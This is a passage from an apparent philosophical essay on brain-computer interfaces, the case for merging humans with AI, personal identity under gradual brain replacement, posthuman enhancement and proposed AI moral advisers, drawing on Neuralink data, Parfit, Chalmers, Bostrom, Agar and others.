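Some devices also send signals into the brain by stimulating neurons with small currents. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes work in which stimulation gave the user of a robotic arm a sense of touch and improved their control of it. Doctors treat epilepsy with implants that respond to abnormal brain activity by stimulating the cortex. But no device can yet put an argument or a specific memory into someone's head.

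### Implants in late 2026

Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident, received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. In *The Merge*, Vance calls him the closest thing we have to a cyborg and describes AI as fused into his brain. That description is generous. The implant let him move a cursor and play chess, using software that worked out where he wanted the cursor to go, but he chose the chess moves himself.

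Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain later came loose. He still set a personal record with only about 15% of his electrodes working, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* Neuralink changed its methods and says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. It had 21 participants in January 2026 and reported no serious harm from the device, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). By November it had more than 30, and it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device. The regulator has not approved the implant itself, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

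The best measured speeds come from very few people:

| Task | Speed | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate: typing by attempted finger movements | 22 words a minute, 1.6% of words wrong | The faster of 2 |
| Neuralink: typing by imagined finger movements | Up to 40 words a minute | The fastest users |
| Neuralink: turning intended speech into text | 75 words a minute, 5.8% errors | 1, in the first week |
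| Neuralink: moving a cursor | 11.32 bits a second | 1 |

The faster of BrainGate's two typists had a spinal cord injury and could still speak, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The slower one had lost the ability to speak because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. The Russian news report *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) gives a speed of 75 words a minute and warns that this is an early result from one person. Neuralink hopes to reach 140, the speed of conversation, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

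The cursor record is measured in bits a second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The score depends on how quickly and accurately the person picks targets and how many there are to pick from. Neuralink says that people with working hands average 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse, and that its record beats most of them. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), a Polish news report, cautions that the figures are the company's own and that laboratories use different tasks.

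The same report describes a cut in recalibration time, a less showy advance that may matter more to users. Brain signals drift over time, so Neuralink's participants had to spend about 10 minutes a day recalibrating their decoders. The company trained new software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, and some participants now need only about 10 minutes a week.

Neuralink has also connected an implant to Grok, an AI model from another of Musk's companies. A man with ALS can think "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and Grok takes over his computer to carry it out. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that this is a prototype with one user and that Neuralink has published no figures on its reliability. The system could change daily life for a man who cannot speak or move. But he still gives the orders and Grok carries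 them out, as an assistant would.

Merge Labs has a more ambitious plan but far fewer results. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company, which launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors. It wants to use ultrasound and specially designed molecules to exchange information with large numbers of neurons, without pushing electrodes into brain tissue. At its launch it had no users, channel counts or speeds to report.

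### Restoring function and enhancing healthy people

An implant that lets a paralysed man use a computer again may offer nothing to a neighbour who can already use a mouse. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, define enhancement as improving someone's functioning beyond what is normal, or giving her an ability that normal people lack. They allow that an intervention can both restore and enhance. The paralysed man regains an ordinary ability, but he does so by controlling a machine with his thoughts, which his neighbour can't do.

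A brain-computer interface is useful to a healthy person if it lets her do something better than before. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 paper, tested a mouse against Brainfingers, a headband that picks up signals at the forehead. Users managed about 5 to 6 bits per second with the mouse and less than half a bit with the headband. Neuralink's implant performs far better than a headband, and its best user slightly outperforms an average mouse user. But few healthy people would accept brain surgery for a slightly faster cursor, when the risks include bleeding, infection and brain damage.

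They might accept it for a new skill, but Jiang is sceptical that a device could provide one. A pianist's skill depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her fingers, what she hears and how she corrects mistakes. If a device copied her brain activity into someone else's brain, it would send his hands instructions suited to hers. Stimulation might help him learn faster, but he would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts into a brain, which would be more useful to somebody trying to keep up with AI.

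### Replacing brain tissue, and uploading

In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagines a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain layer by layer. The surgeon simulates one layer of tissue, lets the patient compare the simulation with the original, removes the tissue and moves to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty and the patient's mind runs on a computer. In other versions, artificial neurons replace the originals one at a time. If each artificial neuron responds to its neighbours exactly as the old one did, the patient will behave as before, but that doesn't establish that he survives.

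Nobody has done anything like this. The nearest experiments concern the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to form new memories. In a study reported in 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues tested epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. They found the patterns of activity that accompanied successful memorising in each patient, then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about a third. This suggests that a device might one day do part of the work of damaged tissue, but the patients still needed their own hippocampus.

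Uploading would replace everything at once. In the usual proposal, technicians would preserve a brain, scan it finely enough to record every connection between its neurons, and then run a simulation of it. The hard part is measuring the connections. Researchers published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, but that brain has only about 140,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has nearly 100 billion. A map also doesn't show how each neuron would respond to its neighbours, which a simulation would need to get right. Storing the measurements would be easier. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the number of connections in a human brain at about 100 trillion and estimates that their strengths would take up about 50 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives.

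### Why Musk and Altman want people to merge with AI

According to Erler and Müller, Musk reasons that AI will keep improving until it makes humans obsolete, unless they radically improve themselves by merging with it. He thinks the main obstacle is communication. People read and listen quickly but can only answer by talking or typing, and he sees this as "a bandwidth problem" that Neuralink should solve.

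Altman made a related argument in a 2017 blog post called *The Merge*. He expected conflict between two species that both want to dominate the planet, and thought humans and AI would do better as a single team. He thought humans would either create digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or find a successful way to merge with it. In his view, the merger had already begun with phones and social media, and it could take the form of electrodes or just close friendships with chatbots.

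Both men have a commercial interest in the conclusion, since their companies make AI models and they have founded firms to connect such models to brains. That doesn't make them wrong, but Altman's two outcomes leave out the possibility that humans live alongside AI without merging with it, as Moravec and Bentham's Bulldog expect or hope.

The argument also works only if merging with a powerful AI makes a person powerful. The man who placed AlphaGo's stones was on the winning side, but he didn't choose the moves. To stay relevant, the human half of a merged being has to contribute something that the AI half would do worse without. Musk argues that a faster link would let people contribute much more.

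### Would a faster link speed up thought?

Zheng and Meister think it would not. They estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second, and typing is their first example. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, which at 5 characters a word is 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second.

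Musk would say that the typist's fingers limit her speed. To test this, Zheng and Meister look at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver first studies the cube, then puts on the blindfold and solves it from memory. In one record attempt, the solver studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or roughly 2^65, so he took in about 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. He did this before making any moves, so his hands probably didn't limit the rate.

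The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits a second. The brain discards nearly all of this and keeps what it needs for the next choice. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through his implant at about 10 bits a second, and they suggest he could use a telephone instead.

The implants so far fit this prediction. By the same arithmetic as for the typist, 75 words a minute is about 6 bits a second, and Neuralink's goal of 140 words a minute is about 12. The cursor record of 11.32 bits a second is close to the 10 to 12 that people achieve in laboratory tests of movement. But nobody can yet tell whether speeds will level off there, because the devices are only now catching up with hands and voices.

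The estimate of 10 bits a second is also rough. Zheng and Meister's own figures run from about 5 bits a second for memorising strings of digits to 50 for recognising objects. They give 13 for listening to a lecture in English and 39 for speech in 17 languages, which shows how much the estimate depends on the method of counting. Yet even at 50 bits a second, people would be far slower than machines.

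A more serious doubt is that these tests measure only what people do through their ordinary bodies, so they could miss a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the head. Jiang accepts that such a stream might exist, and if it does, an implant might release it. But he doubts that it is thousands of times faster, because the brain evolved to control a body and works at the pace of its muscles.

He also points out that reading a brain faster doesn't make a person express herself faster. Suppose the plant manager considers sending a false reading, feels ashamed and decides against it. A good enough implant could detect the idea before she rejected it. If the AI acted on it at once, the system would be very fast, but it would send a reading she was about to reject. If the AI waited for her to confirm, the system could go no faster than she decides.

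Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, defends faster interfaces in a different way. His *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* compares the brain to a car on a motorway, whose number plate has only a few characters but takes a sharp camera to read. Likewise, an implant may need thousands of electrodes to read a choice of only a few bits. This explains how Paradromics can report more than 200 bits a second in a benchmark of its own device without showing that anybody thinks at that rate.

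Angle adds that there is more to life than making choices. He imagines a game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each choice is one bit of information, which a paralysed player could send to a robot, but he would miss the fun of throwing the ball. That loss is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost their sight or movement. It doesn't support Musk's argument, which is about keeping up with AI.

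A merged person could still get more done with each bit of information. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed user who says three words to a robot assistant and gets a sip of beer, because the robot works out the rest. A manager could likewise tell an AI to fix a leak and leave the details to it, but she can already do that by talking.

### Would competition remove the human part?

Even if merging made people far more capable, they would still have to compete with AI systems that had no human part to slow them down. Suppose two companies each run chemical plants that require 1,000 decisions an hour. At the first company, an AI makes all of them. At the second, the AI is merged with the manager, who takes 30 seconds to confirm each decision. She can confirm only 120 an hour, so her company falls behind.

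Her company could ask her to confirm only 1 decision in 100. This would take her 5 minutes an hour and slow nothing down, but the AI would make the other 99% of decisions without her. When the company next wanted to save money, someone would question whether it still needed her to do this.

For some years after computers overtook the world chess champion, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone. The programs then improved so much that a human partner is now more likely to spoil a good move than to find a better one. Zheng and Meister expect human drivers to become a hindrance in the same way. Once people no longer drive, engineers can rebuild junctions for machines that react far faster, and people will have to keep off them.

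One reply is that some AIs might value human experience and find it easier to share a living brain than to imitate one. That is possible, but the survival of the human part would then depend on the preferences of machines that don't exist yet.

People can change the rules of competition. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit although the autopilot does most of the flying, partly because regulators insist on it. A law could likewise require a human to approve the most important decisions. Such a law need not be much of a burden, because choosing a goal or forbidding a method takes so little information that ten bits a second is plenty.

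Governments would have to enforce the law everywhere, or companies would move their plants to a country without it. The law would help people who had never merged just as much. If it kept a human in charge of the important decisions, the manager could approve them by phone, without an implant. Musk and Altman recommend merger as a way for humans to keep up with AI, but this reply succeeds only if humans don't have to keep up.

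The manager could also replace the slow parts of her brain with faster artificial ones, until no part of her held the AI back. Competitors would then have no reason to remove her human part, because her brain would no longer be biological. But she would gain nothing if the being that kept up with the AI was no longer her.

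## Whether the merged being would still be us

Merger is an alternative to replacement only if something that matters about people survives it. Suppose the manager of the chemical plant decides to merge completely. Every month for 100 months, a surgeon removes 1% of her original brain and puts AI components in its place. She has a small implant after the first operation and, more than eight years later, a wholly artificial brain in the body she was born with. Suppose for now that each component does exactly what the old tissue did, so her family notices no difference.

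### One hundred operations

"The same person" can mean someone exactly alike or the very same individual. Derek Parfit illustrates the difference in *The Unimportance of Identity* with billiard balls. Two white balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, and if he paints one red, it looks different but is still the same ball. Similarly, a man who says that marriage has made him a different person means that he has changed, though he still exists. The manager wants to know whether anyone alive after the operations will be her, and a close resemblance doesn't settle that.

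On a bodily account, she survives as long as her body does, and the brain is usually the part that counts. The first operation doesn't threaten her survival, since surgeons remove larger pieces of brain from patients with tumours. At month 50 she still has half her brain, and some people have lived for decades after losing a whole hemisphere. By month 100, defenders of this account have to decide what makes a brain the same brain. She is dead if it must contain some of the original tissue, but alive if new parts can gradually replace all of it. Living cells constantly replace their own atoms, which gives the second answer some support, but they do this without a surgeon.

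On a psychological account, she survives if overlapping chains of memory, intention and character link her to the later person. Perfect components would preserve all of these, but real ones might not. Suppose each monthly operation removes 3% of her remaining original memories and traits. About 22% of the original would be left at month 50 (0.97^50) and about 5% at month 100. She would still survive on this account, because she would be 97% the same from one month to the next and the chain would never break, but she would end up with very little in common with the woman who consented to the operations.

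Parfit thinks the question of whether someone would survive a change can lack an answer. He imagines a machine that replaces some percentage of his cells with exact duplicates in a single operation. At 0% he clearly survives, and at 100% many people would call the result a mere replica. At 30, 50 or 70%, it is hard to say whether he survives. If there were always a right answer, replacing a few critical cells would have to end his life. Nobody could ever find those cells, because whoever woke up would believe he was Parfit. He concludes that in some of these cases it is neither true nor false that he survives, and that nothing remains to be discovered, just as someone who knows about every tree on a hill learns nothing more about them by asking whether they form a copse.

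Parfit (1987) thinks identity is not what people should care about. He imagines meeting his own replica and then learning that he himself is about to die. The replica will look after his children and finish his book. Parfit calls this prospect "about as good as ordinary survival", because the replica has his memories, plans and character.

| | Month 1 | Month 50 | Month 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily account, original tissue required | She survives | She probably survives | She is dead |
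| Bodily account, new parts allowed | She survives | She survives | She survives |
| Psychological continuity | She survives | She survives | She survives |
| Parfit | She survives | There may be no answer | There may be no answer, but it is about as good as survival |

Many people would accept the 100 small operations but refuse to have the whole brain replaced at once. Parfit doubts that this makes sense. He compares a surgeon who swaps a brain's parts one at a time with a surgeon who takes out all the old parts before putting in the new ones. The two patients end up with identical brains, and the only difference is that one patient's new parts were attached to old ones for a while. He finds it hard to believe that this could be the difference between life and death. If he is right, spreading the manager's surgery over eight years makes her more likely to survive only by giving her time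 to change her mind.

### Would she still be conscious?

None of this would comfort her if the components did everything her neurons did except produce consciousness. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that this could happen, because nobody yet knows whether microchips can support consciousness. If they can't, a person who replaces her brain part by part will at some point stop having experiences, though she may go on talking as if she had them.

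Schneider also argues that merging could end the person even if the chips were conscious. Enthusiasts for merging often think of a person as a pattern of memories and dispositions that a machine could carry as well as a brain could. But people would merge in order to change that pattern, and on their view a big enough change would produce a different person. Nobody can say how much change is too much, so someone who keeps buying upgrades might cease to exist without anyone noticing.

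The premise that a big change of pattern ends a person is doubtful. A woman of 40 has almost nothing in common with the two-year-old she was, yet nobody thinks the two-year-old died. Schneider's worry about consciousness is harder to dismiss, but she has no evidence that silicon lacks what consciousness needs, only the fact that nobody has shown that it doesn't. She proposes to find out by replacing part of the brain that experience depends on with a chip and asking the patient whether anything is missing. But a perfect chip would send the same signals to the patient's mouth as the old tissue did, so the patient would report that nothing was missing even if something was.

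David Chalmers, who helped devise the example of Otto's notebook, uses this same fact to argue that consciousness would survive. His 1995 paper *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* considers a brain whose neurons are replaced one by one with chips that do the same job. Suppose the manager has no experiences left at month 100. If they vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron ended all her experience, which is hard to believe. If they faded, then at month 50 the bright red warning light on the tank looks dull pink to her. Yet she says and believes it is bright red, because her components work exactly as her neurons did. She reasons well about everything else but is wrong about every experience she has. Chalmers thinks no rational being could be so wrong about its own experiences, so he concludes that hers probably never faded.

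That last step is the weak one. Some people who go blind after brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers can answer that their reasoning is damaged too, while the manager's is not. But someone who suspects that silicon can't feel already believes that a mind could work the same way without feeling anything. If so, the manager's beliefs will depend on how her mind works rather than on what she feels, and she will be wrong about her own feelings, which is the mistake Chalmers thinks impossible.

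The argument also applies only to exact substitutes, which would not by themselves help her keep up with AI. After month 100, when all of them had been fitted, she could run the whole brain faster and still preserve the organisation that Chalmers thinks consciousness depends on. But to gain abilities that no human brain has, she would need components that worked differently from neurons, and his argument would no longer show that she was conscious.

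### Memory and moral character

Components that worked differently might also change her morals. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who opposes radical enhancement, illustrates the danger with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truly Human Enhancement*, aliens in the film take over sleeping humans, who keep all their memories but acquire the aliens' values. The victims still seem to have been harmed, which suggests that memory alone is not enough for survival.

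In an experiment published in 2014 by the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols, participants read about a man who had part of his brain replaced. They were less inclined to call him the same person in versions where he lost his conscience than in versions where he lost his memories. In 2015 Strohminger and Nichols reported on 248 relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour; Alzheimer's disease, which damages memory; or ALS, which mainly affects movement. Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change in who the patient was. Across the three groups, moral changes were the best predictor of such reports, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

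So if the merged manager remembered everything but became ruthless, her husband might well say she was gone. But people often say this about someone they still visit and look after, and a wife who says her husband is no longer the man she married doesn't consider herself a widow. The relatives may have meant, in Parfit's terms, that the patient was no longer similar, so the studies can't show that anyone had ceased to exist. They do show that a change of moral character can destroy much of what other people value in a person, even when her memory is intact.

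The studies also dealt mostly with people who had got worse. In a 2015 experiment, Kevin Tobia described a man whose character changed after an accident. Participants were more likely to call him a different person if he had gone from kind to cruel than from cruel to kind. If the manager's components made her honest, her husband might say she had become her true self. But *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan 2023) notes that the philosopher Parker Crutchfield has argued that moral enhancement, too, could split a person's identity into a self before and a self after.

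People might also remove moral traits on purpose, which makes even defenders of enhancement uneasy. IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* asks whether enhanced beings should be free to delete all their fellow-feeling for ordinary humans.

### Becoming posthuman

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, thinks that people should hope for very large changes. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one capacity far beyond what any human can reach without new technology. It might stay healthy for centuries, understand things that nobody now can, or feel more deeply. People already want more health and understanding, and he sees no reason why the best amount should be the current human maximum. He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A villager who climbed the ridge and saw plains, lakes and forests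 beyond it could reasonably guess that some of that land was worth having.

Even if posthuman lives would be good, becoming posthuman might not be good for anyone. Bostrom gives the example of Joe Bloggs, whose life is worse than the composer Joseph Haydn's. Bloggs would still gain nothing by turning into Haydn, because he would lose his memories, goals and personality, and might cease to exist. But someone who becomes posthuman could keep all three. Bostrom thinks her identity is safest if the change is gradual, adds abilities without removing old ones, and involves only steps she freely and competently chooses. It also helps if she keeps her memories, many of her desires and relationships, and a sense that the change belongs to the story of her life. He points out that children change at least as much when they grow up, and that we would pity a child who couldn't grow up.

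In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) replies that children want to grow up. He argues that an eight-year-old should defer to her adult self, who will be better informed, because she expects to become that adult and looks forward to it. An adult who doesn't expect to become posthuman owes no such deference to an imaginary superior self. If she loves her husband and Jane Austen's novels, she may refuse a change that would make both seem trivial to her. Making the change gradual doesn't answer the objection, since nobody wants dementia just because it comes on slowly.

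The comparison with dementia is only partly fair, because dementia takes abilities away and enhancement is supposed to add them. Agar argues that a person could gain abilities and still lose what she cares about. Whether she would is a factual question, and we have no direct evidence because nobody has been radically enhanced. Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the conservative bias*, gives reasons to doubt that sharper minds or longer lives would change people's values as severely as Agar predicts. Bostrom likewise observes that people who learn to appreciate difficult modern music can still enjoy folk songs.

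Agar doesn't think that posthumans would be worse than humans. He doesn't think chimpanzees are worse than humans either, but he doesn't want to become one. He bases this on the view that members of one species can properly value experiences that have no value for members of another, and he infers that humans should not pursue radical enhancement. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) supplies a premise that this inference needs, that people should honour or promote what is valuable. But if posthuman experiences are valuable for posthumans, the same premise gives us some reason to bring those experiences about. Agar's argument is therefore a stronger case against radically enhancing one's own brain than against ever creating posthumans.

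Agar (2025) has since narrowed his objection further in *How going to space changes the debate about radical human enhancement*. He still accepts that radical enhancement may be unwise and immoral for people who stay on Earth, but he now thinks that people who settle in space will need it.

Brennan tries to reach Bostrom's goal while avoiding Agar's objection. He proposes that each generation accept only a moderate improvement over its own starting point. Doctors would make some of the changes before birth or in infancy, so that nobody would live through a radical one. After many generations, people would be far beyond present humans, and no individual would have lost her identity. But everyone alive today would be dead by then. Like Shiller's proposal, Brennan's protects people from a dangerous change by leaving it to their descendants.

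### How enhancement could end the species

If those descendants were different enough, humanity would have died out without anyone being killed. Rueda (2022) explains how in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*. Biologists generally put organisms in the same species if they share an ancestry, have similar genomes and can interbreed. People whose genes were edited as embryos would pass the edits on to their children. Over a very long time, the edits could add up until edited and unedited people could no longer have children together. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct once the last unedited line ended.

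Artificial brains are different because children don't inherit them. If the manager had a baby after month 100, it would be an ordinary human baby. Merger would end the species only if merged people stopped having human children, perhaps because they had given up their bodies as well.

Oderberg (2014), in *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?*, argues that we should classify organisms by form and characteristic function rather than by ancestry and genes, just as chemists classify hydrogen by its structure regardless of when it formed. He thinks that a truly superhuman species with bodies is impossible. If he is right, any enhanced descendants with bodies would either still be human or not be superior in kind. This leaves open what to say about minds that run on computers.

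Rueda then considers an argument that ending the species could be a duty, and rejects it with three objections. The argument starts from Savulescu's principle about selecting the child with the best expected life. Applied to humanity as a whole, this suggests what Rueda calls the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity: people have a moral duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than what came before. As in Shiller's argument, someone who cared impartially about well-being might then have to accept human extinction to bring that existence about.

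Rueda calls the first the replacement problem. Large parts of the population would refuse to take part, so the world would contain both humans and posthumans, perhaps with new hierarchies and violence between them. A defender of the principle can reply that a mixed world might still be better than one without posthumans. He answers that the principle aims at a complete changeover. His argument is a good objection to requiring everyone to take part, but it doesn't show that nobody should take part.

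Rueda's second objection concerns justice between generations. People now alive and animals in laboratories would bear the burdens, and money spent on enhancement could not go to fighting poverty or climate change. The benefits would go to beings who might never exist, because an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway. A utilitarian might accept the burdens if the benefits were large enough, but Rueda thinks it unfair and irrational to stake so much on something so uncertain. His objection would be weaker if enhancement became cheap and helped the people who used it first.

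The third is an alignment problem, though not one about controlling AI. Humans don't know what posthumans would value, just as a chimpanzee can't imagine what humans care about. Bostrom replies that people's own values give them good reason to want more intelligence and longer health. Rueda accepts that they value these things now but doubts that their idea of a good posthuman life would suit actual posthumans. Posthumans might even be dissatisfied and seek their own extinction in favour of something better still. The same could happen to the successors Dietrich and Shiller propose, because if humans should make way for better beings, those beings should also make way as soon as they can build something better.

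Rueda concludes that people have no duty to bring about their own extinction for the sake of posthumans. His objections apply much more to a programme for the whole species than to one woman who pays for her own operations. She would also keep her values, at least at first, so she would have less reason than a distant ancestor to fear that the result would not suit her.

### The same end by two routes

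Two imaginary towns sit on opposite banks of the river below the plant. In Northbank, the merger case, all 1,000 residents, including the manager, have their brains replaced over 100 months. They later exchange their bodies for machines and have no more children. In Southbank, the replacement case, engineers build 1,000 artificial beings to take over, while the human residents have no more children and die of old age. A century later, neither town has any humans left, and each has 1,000 artificial inhabitants, equally happy, clever and kind.

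Someone who judges only by the result has no reason to prefer either town. But continuity made a difference to the people who lived through the change. If Parfit is right about what matters, Northbank's residents gained many extra years to finish their work and see their friends. The manager can still answer for the solvent in the river, apologise to the people who fell ill and compensate them. Southbank's successors have done nothing wrong, so they can't apologise for her. These advantages will end when newly built beings replace Northbank's merged residents, and nobody in either town will then remember having been human.

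Consent can count against merger. If Northbank's employers dismissed anyone who refused the operations, while Southbank's residents freely chose to have no more children, Southbank would have treated its people better. Consent is also harder to establish when the operations change the person who gives it. If a component fitted at month 30 made the manager more enthusiastic about surgery, the manufacturer would be partly responsible for her agreement at month 31. To guard against this, she and her doctors could agree in advance which changes would stop the operations, and let someone with an unaltered brain judge whether those changes had happened.

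If Northbank forced its residents, the people living there a century later might still have excellent lives. Bostrom compares posthuman abilities to health, which is just as good for a patient however she got it. He contrasts this with winning a medal, which loses its value if the athlete cheated. He adds that people alive today owe their existence to thousands of years of war and rape, but this doesn't make their lives worthless. Wronging people along the way can therefore be a decisive reason not to start, even if the resulting lives would be just as good.

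Northbank's residents also had to become as kind as Southbank's successors. Perfect copies of human brain tissue, even 100 of them, would not have achieved that, so at some point a component must have changed the manager's character. If that happened without her knowledge, Northbank lost some of the continuity that made it preferable. If she asked for the change, she chose moral enhancement and might have been able to get it without replacing the rest of her brain.

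## Whether AI makes people more moral

The plant manager could try to become a better person without surgery by asking an AI what she ought to do. Philosophers have designed several AI moral advisers. In *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, Berber (2025) calls all these designs speculative and says that, to her knowledge, nobody had yet built a tool specifically for moral enhancement. But people already take their quarrels and dilemmas to ordinary chatbots, and psychologists have begun to measure the effects.

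### Advisers that start from the user's own values

In 2015, Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed an AI that would monitor its user's body and surroundings as well as advise her. It would alert her when a situation was morally important and warn her when something was likely to distort her judgement. For example, sleep deprivation seems to make people more inclined to decide by adding up harms and benefits, so the AI might warn a tired user that her present view may not match her lasting principles.

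The AI would also need information about the user's principles. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes Savulescu and Maslen's description of one method. The user gives each value on a list a weight between 0 and 1. The AI scores each of the user's options from −1 (fully compromises a value) to 1 (fully upholds it), then uses the weights to recommend an option.

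Suppose the AI scores reporting the leak as 1 for not harming others, 1 for obeying the law and −0.5 for family, because the manager's children would miss out on the bonus. Giving a false reading gets the opposite scores. If her weights for the three values are 1, 0.5 and 0.8, reporting scores 1 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 and lying scores −1.1. But if her weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 1, reporting scores −0.2 and lying scores 0.2, so the AI would advise her to lie. It would also adjust the weights to match her behaviour, so it might remind her of the law less the more often she broke it.

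Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu's 2018 design would guard against this. The user chooses a moral outlook from several, and the AI works out what an ideal observer with that outlook would recommend. An ideal observer knows all the facts and is impartial, calm and consistent. For example, the AI would tell a user who says she cares about animal welfare which eggs to buy. Moral experts would program basic limits so that the AI could not recommend plainly immoral acts. These limits would probably rule out the false reading, but the experts would then have decided part of what is right on the manager's behalf. Berber objects that forbidding certain values restricts people's freedom to choose wrongly. This seems a small loss, since the manager could still ignore the advice.

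Klincewicz shows that a person can choose good values and still not benefit from such an adviser. He imagines John, a white American whose family and neighbours brought him up to be racist. John sees a police officer abusing a Chinese person and doesn't report it. He sincerely gives justice and benevolence the highest weight, so Savulescu and Maslen's AI advises him to report the officer. John ignores the advice because he thinks Chinese people don't matter. Reminding him that the victim is Chinese may only confirm his decision.

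### Advisers that argue or ask questions

Klincewicz would have the AI argue with John. It would take in the situation and his question, answer yes or no, and defend its answer from premises he might accept, perhaps drawn from Kant, utilitarianism or Rawls's theory of justice. The decision would still be John's, and Klincewicz expects him to follow his prejudice. But John would know that he was contradicting himself, and he might trust the machine more than his racist beliefs. People often trust automated systems more than they should, and Klincewicz wants designers to take advantage of this.

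That plan is hard to reconcile with his reply to the charge of paternalism. He says the machine would respect John's autonomy because it would persuade him with reasons rather than coerce or manipulate him. But if John gives in because he overrates computers, the reasons have done little to persuade him, and a machine that argued for the opposite view might have persuaded him just as well. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found a similar effect in 2023. They showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of the advice favoured the sacrifice and some opposed it, and participants' judgements shifted towards the advice they had read. About four in five said they would have judged the same way without it.

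Machines can also change minds with evidence. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people debated GPT-4, an OpenAI model, about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. This gives Klincewicz some support, although facts can refute a conspiracy theory more easily than they can refute contempt for a group of people.

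The Socratic assistant that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020 would question its user about her decision rather than give a verdict. She states her decision and her reasons, and the AI looks for factual errors, vague concepts, contradictions and signs of bias. It might then ask what she means by a word, or whether she has noticed that two of her claims conflict. Since the AI has no list of values to hold her to, she may change her values as well as her decision.

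*AI Moral Enhancement* (Volkman and Gabriels, 2023) proposes giving a user several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition, such as Stoicism or Confucianism. The mentors would discuss a moral problem with the user and perhaps with one another, and the user would compare what they said. Volkman and Gabriels reject a single AI oracle because it assumes that people have already settled many moral questions they are still working out. Berber fears that so many viewpoints could leave users unable to decide, or convinced that no answer is better than another.

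In *Rage against the authority machines*, Ethan Landes, Cristina Voinea and Radu Uszkai ask how people should learn from any of these machines. They compare telling a friend that it is raining with pointing at the window so that she looks for herself. She learns the same fact either way, but if she is only told, her belief depends on the speaker. They call an AI an authority machine if its makers intend users to take its word, and an inspiration machine if it helps users work things out. A manager who sees why a false reading is wrong can apply the reason to a new case, such as a faulty alarm. If she had only obeyed an authority machine, she would be morally no better than before once it broke down.

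Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favour the Socratic assistant, but they recognise that a question can also be a command, as "Are you sure you want to order steak?" may be. A flat statement can also inspire a user who treats it as a claim to examine. The assistant's effect therefore depends largely on the user, who must take it seriously enough to think about its output but not so seriously that she simply obeys.

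If the manager asked about the leak, the five designs might produce these replies:

| Design | Possible reply to the manager | Who decides what counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Savulescu and Maslen | Reporting fits her chosen values, and she is short of sleep | The manager, through her weights |
| Giubilini and Savulescu | An impartial observer with her outlook would report the leak | The manager, within limits that experts set |
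| Klincewicz | She should report it, because she could not accept a rule that let every plant lie | The designers, who choose the moral theories |
| Lara and Deckers | Why does she call the reading paperwork, and who relies on it? | The manager, after questioning |
| Volkman and Gabriels | A Stoic mentor asks whether she needs the bonus, and a Confucian one asks what she owes the town | The manager, after comparing traditions |

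In all five cases, the manager still decides what to do. A machine that could override her would amount to handoff. Berber thinks that such a machine would improve conduct fastest if its moral decisions really were better than people's, but that people would lose their independence and their practice at moral reasoning. The Socratic assistant preserves both, but Berber finds it hard to see it as more than an advanced tool for moral education. It would be more accessible than a philosophy course, but it would still be slow and need patient users, and John might never switch it on.

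### Judgement and follow-through

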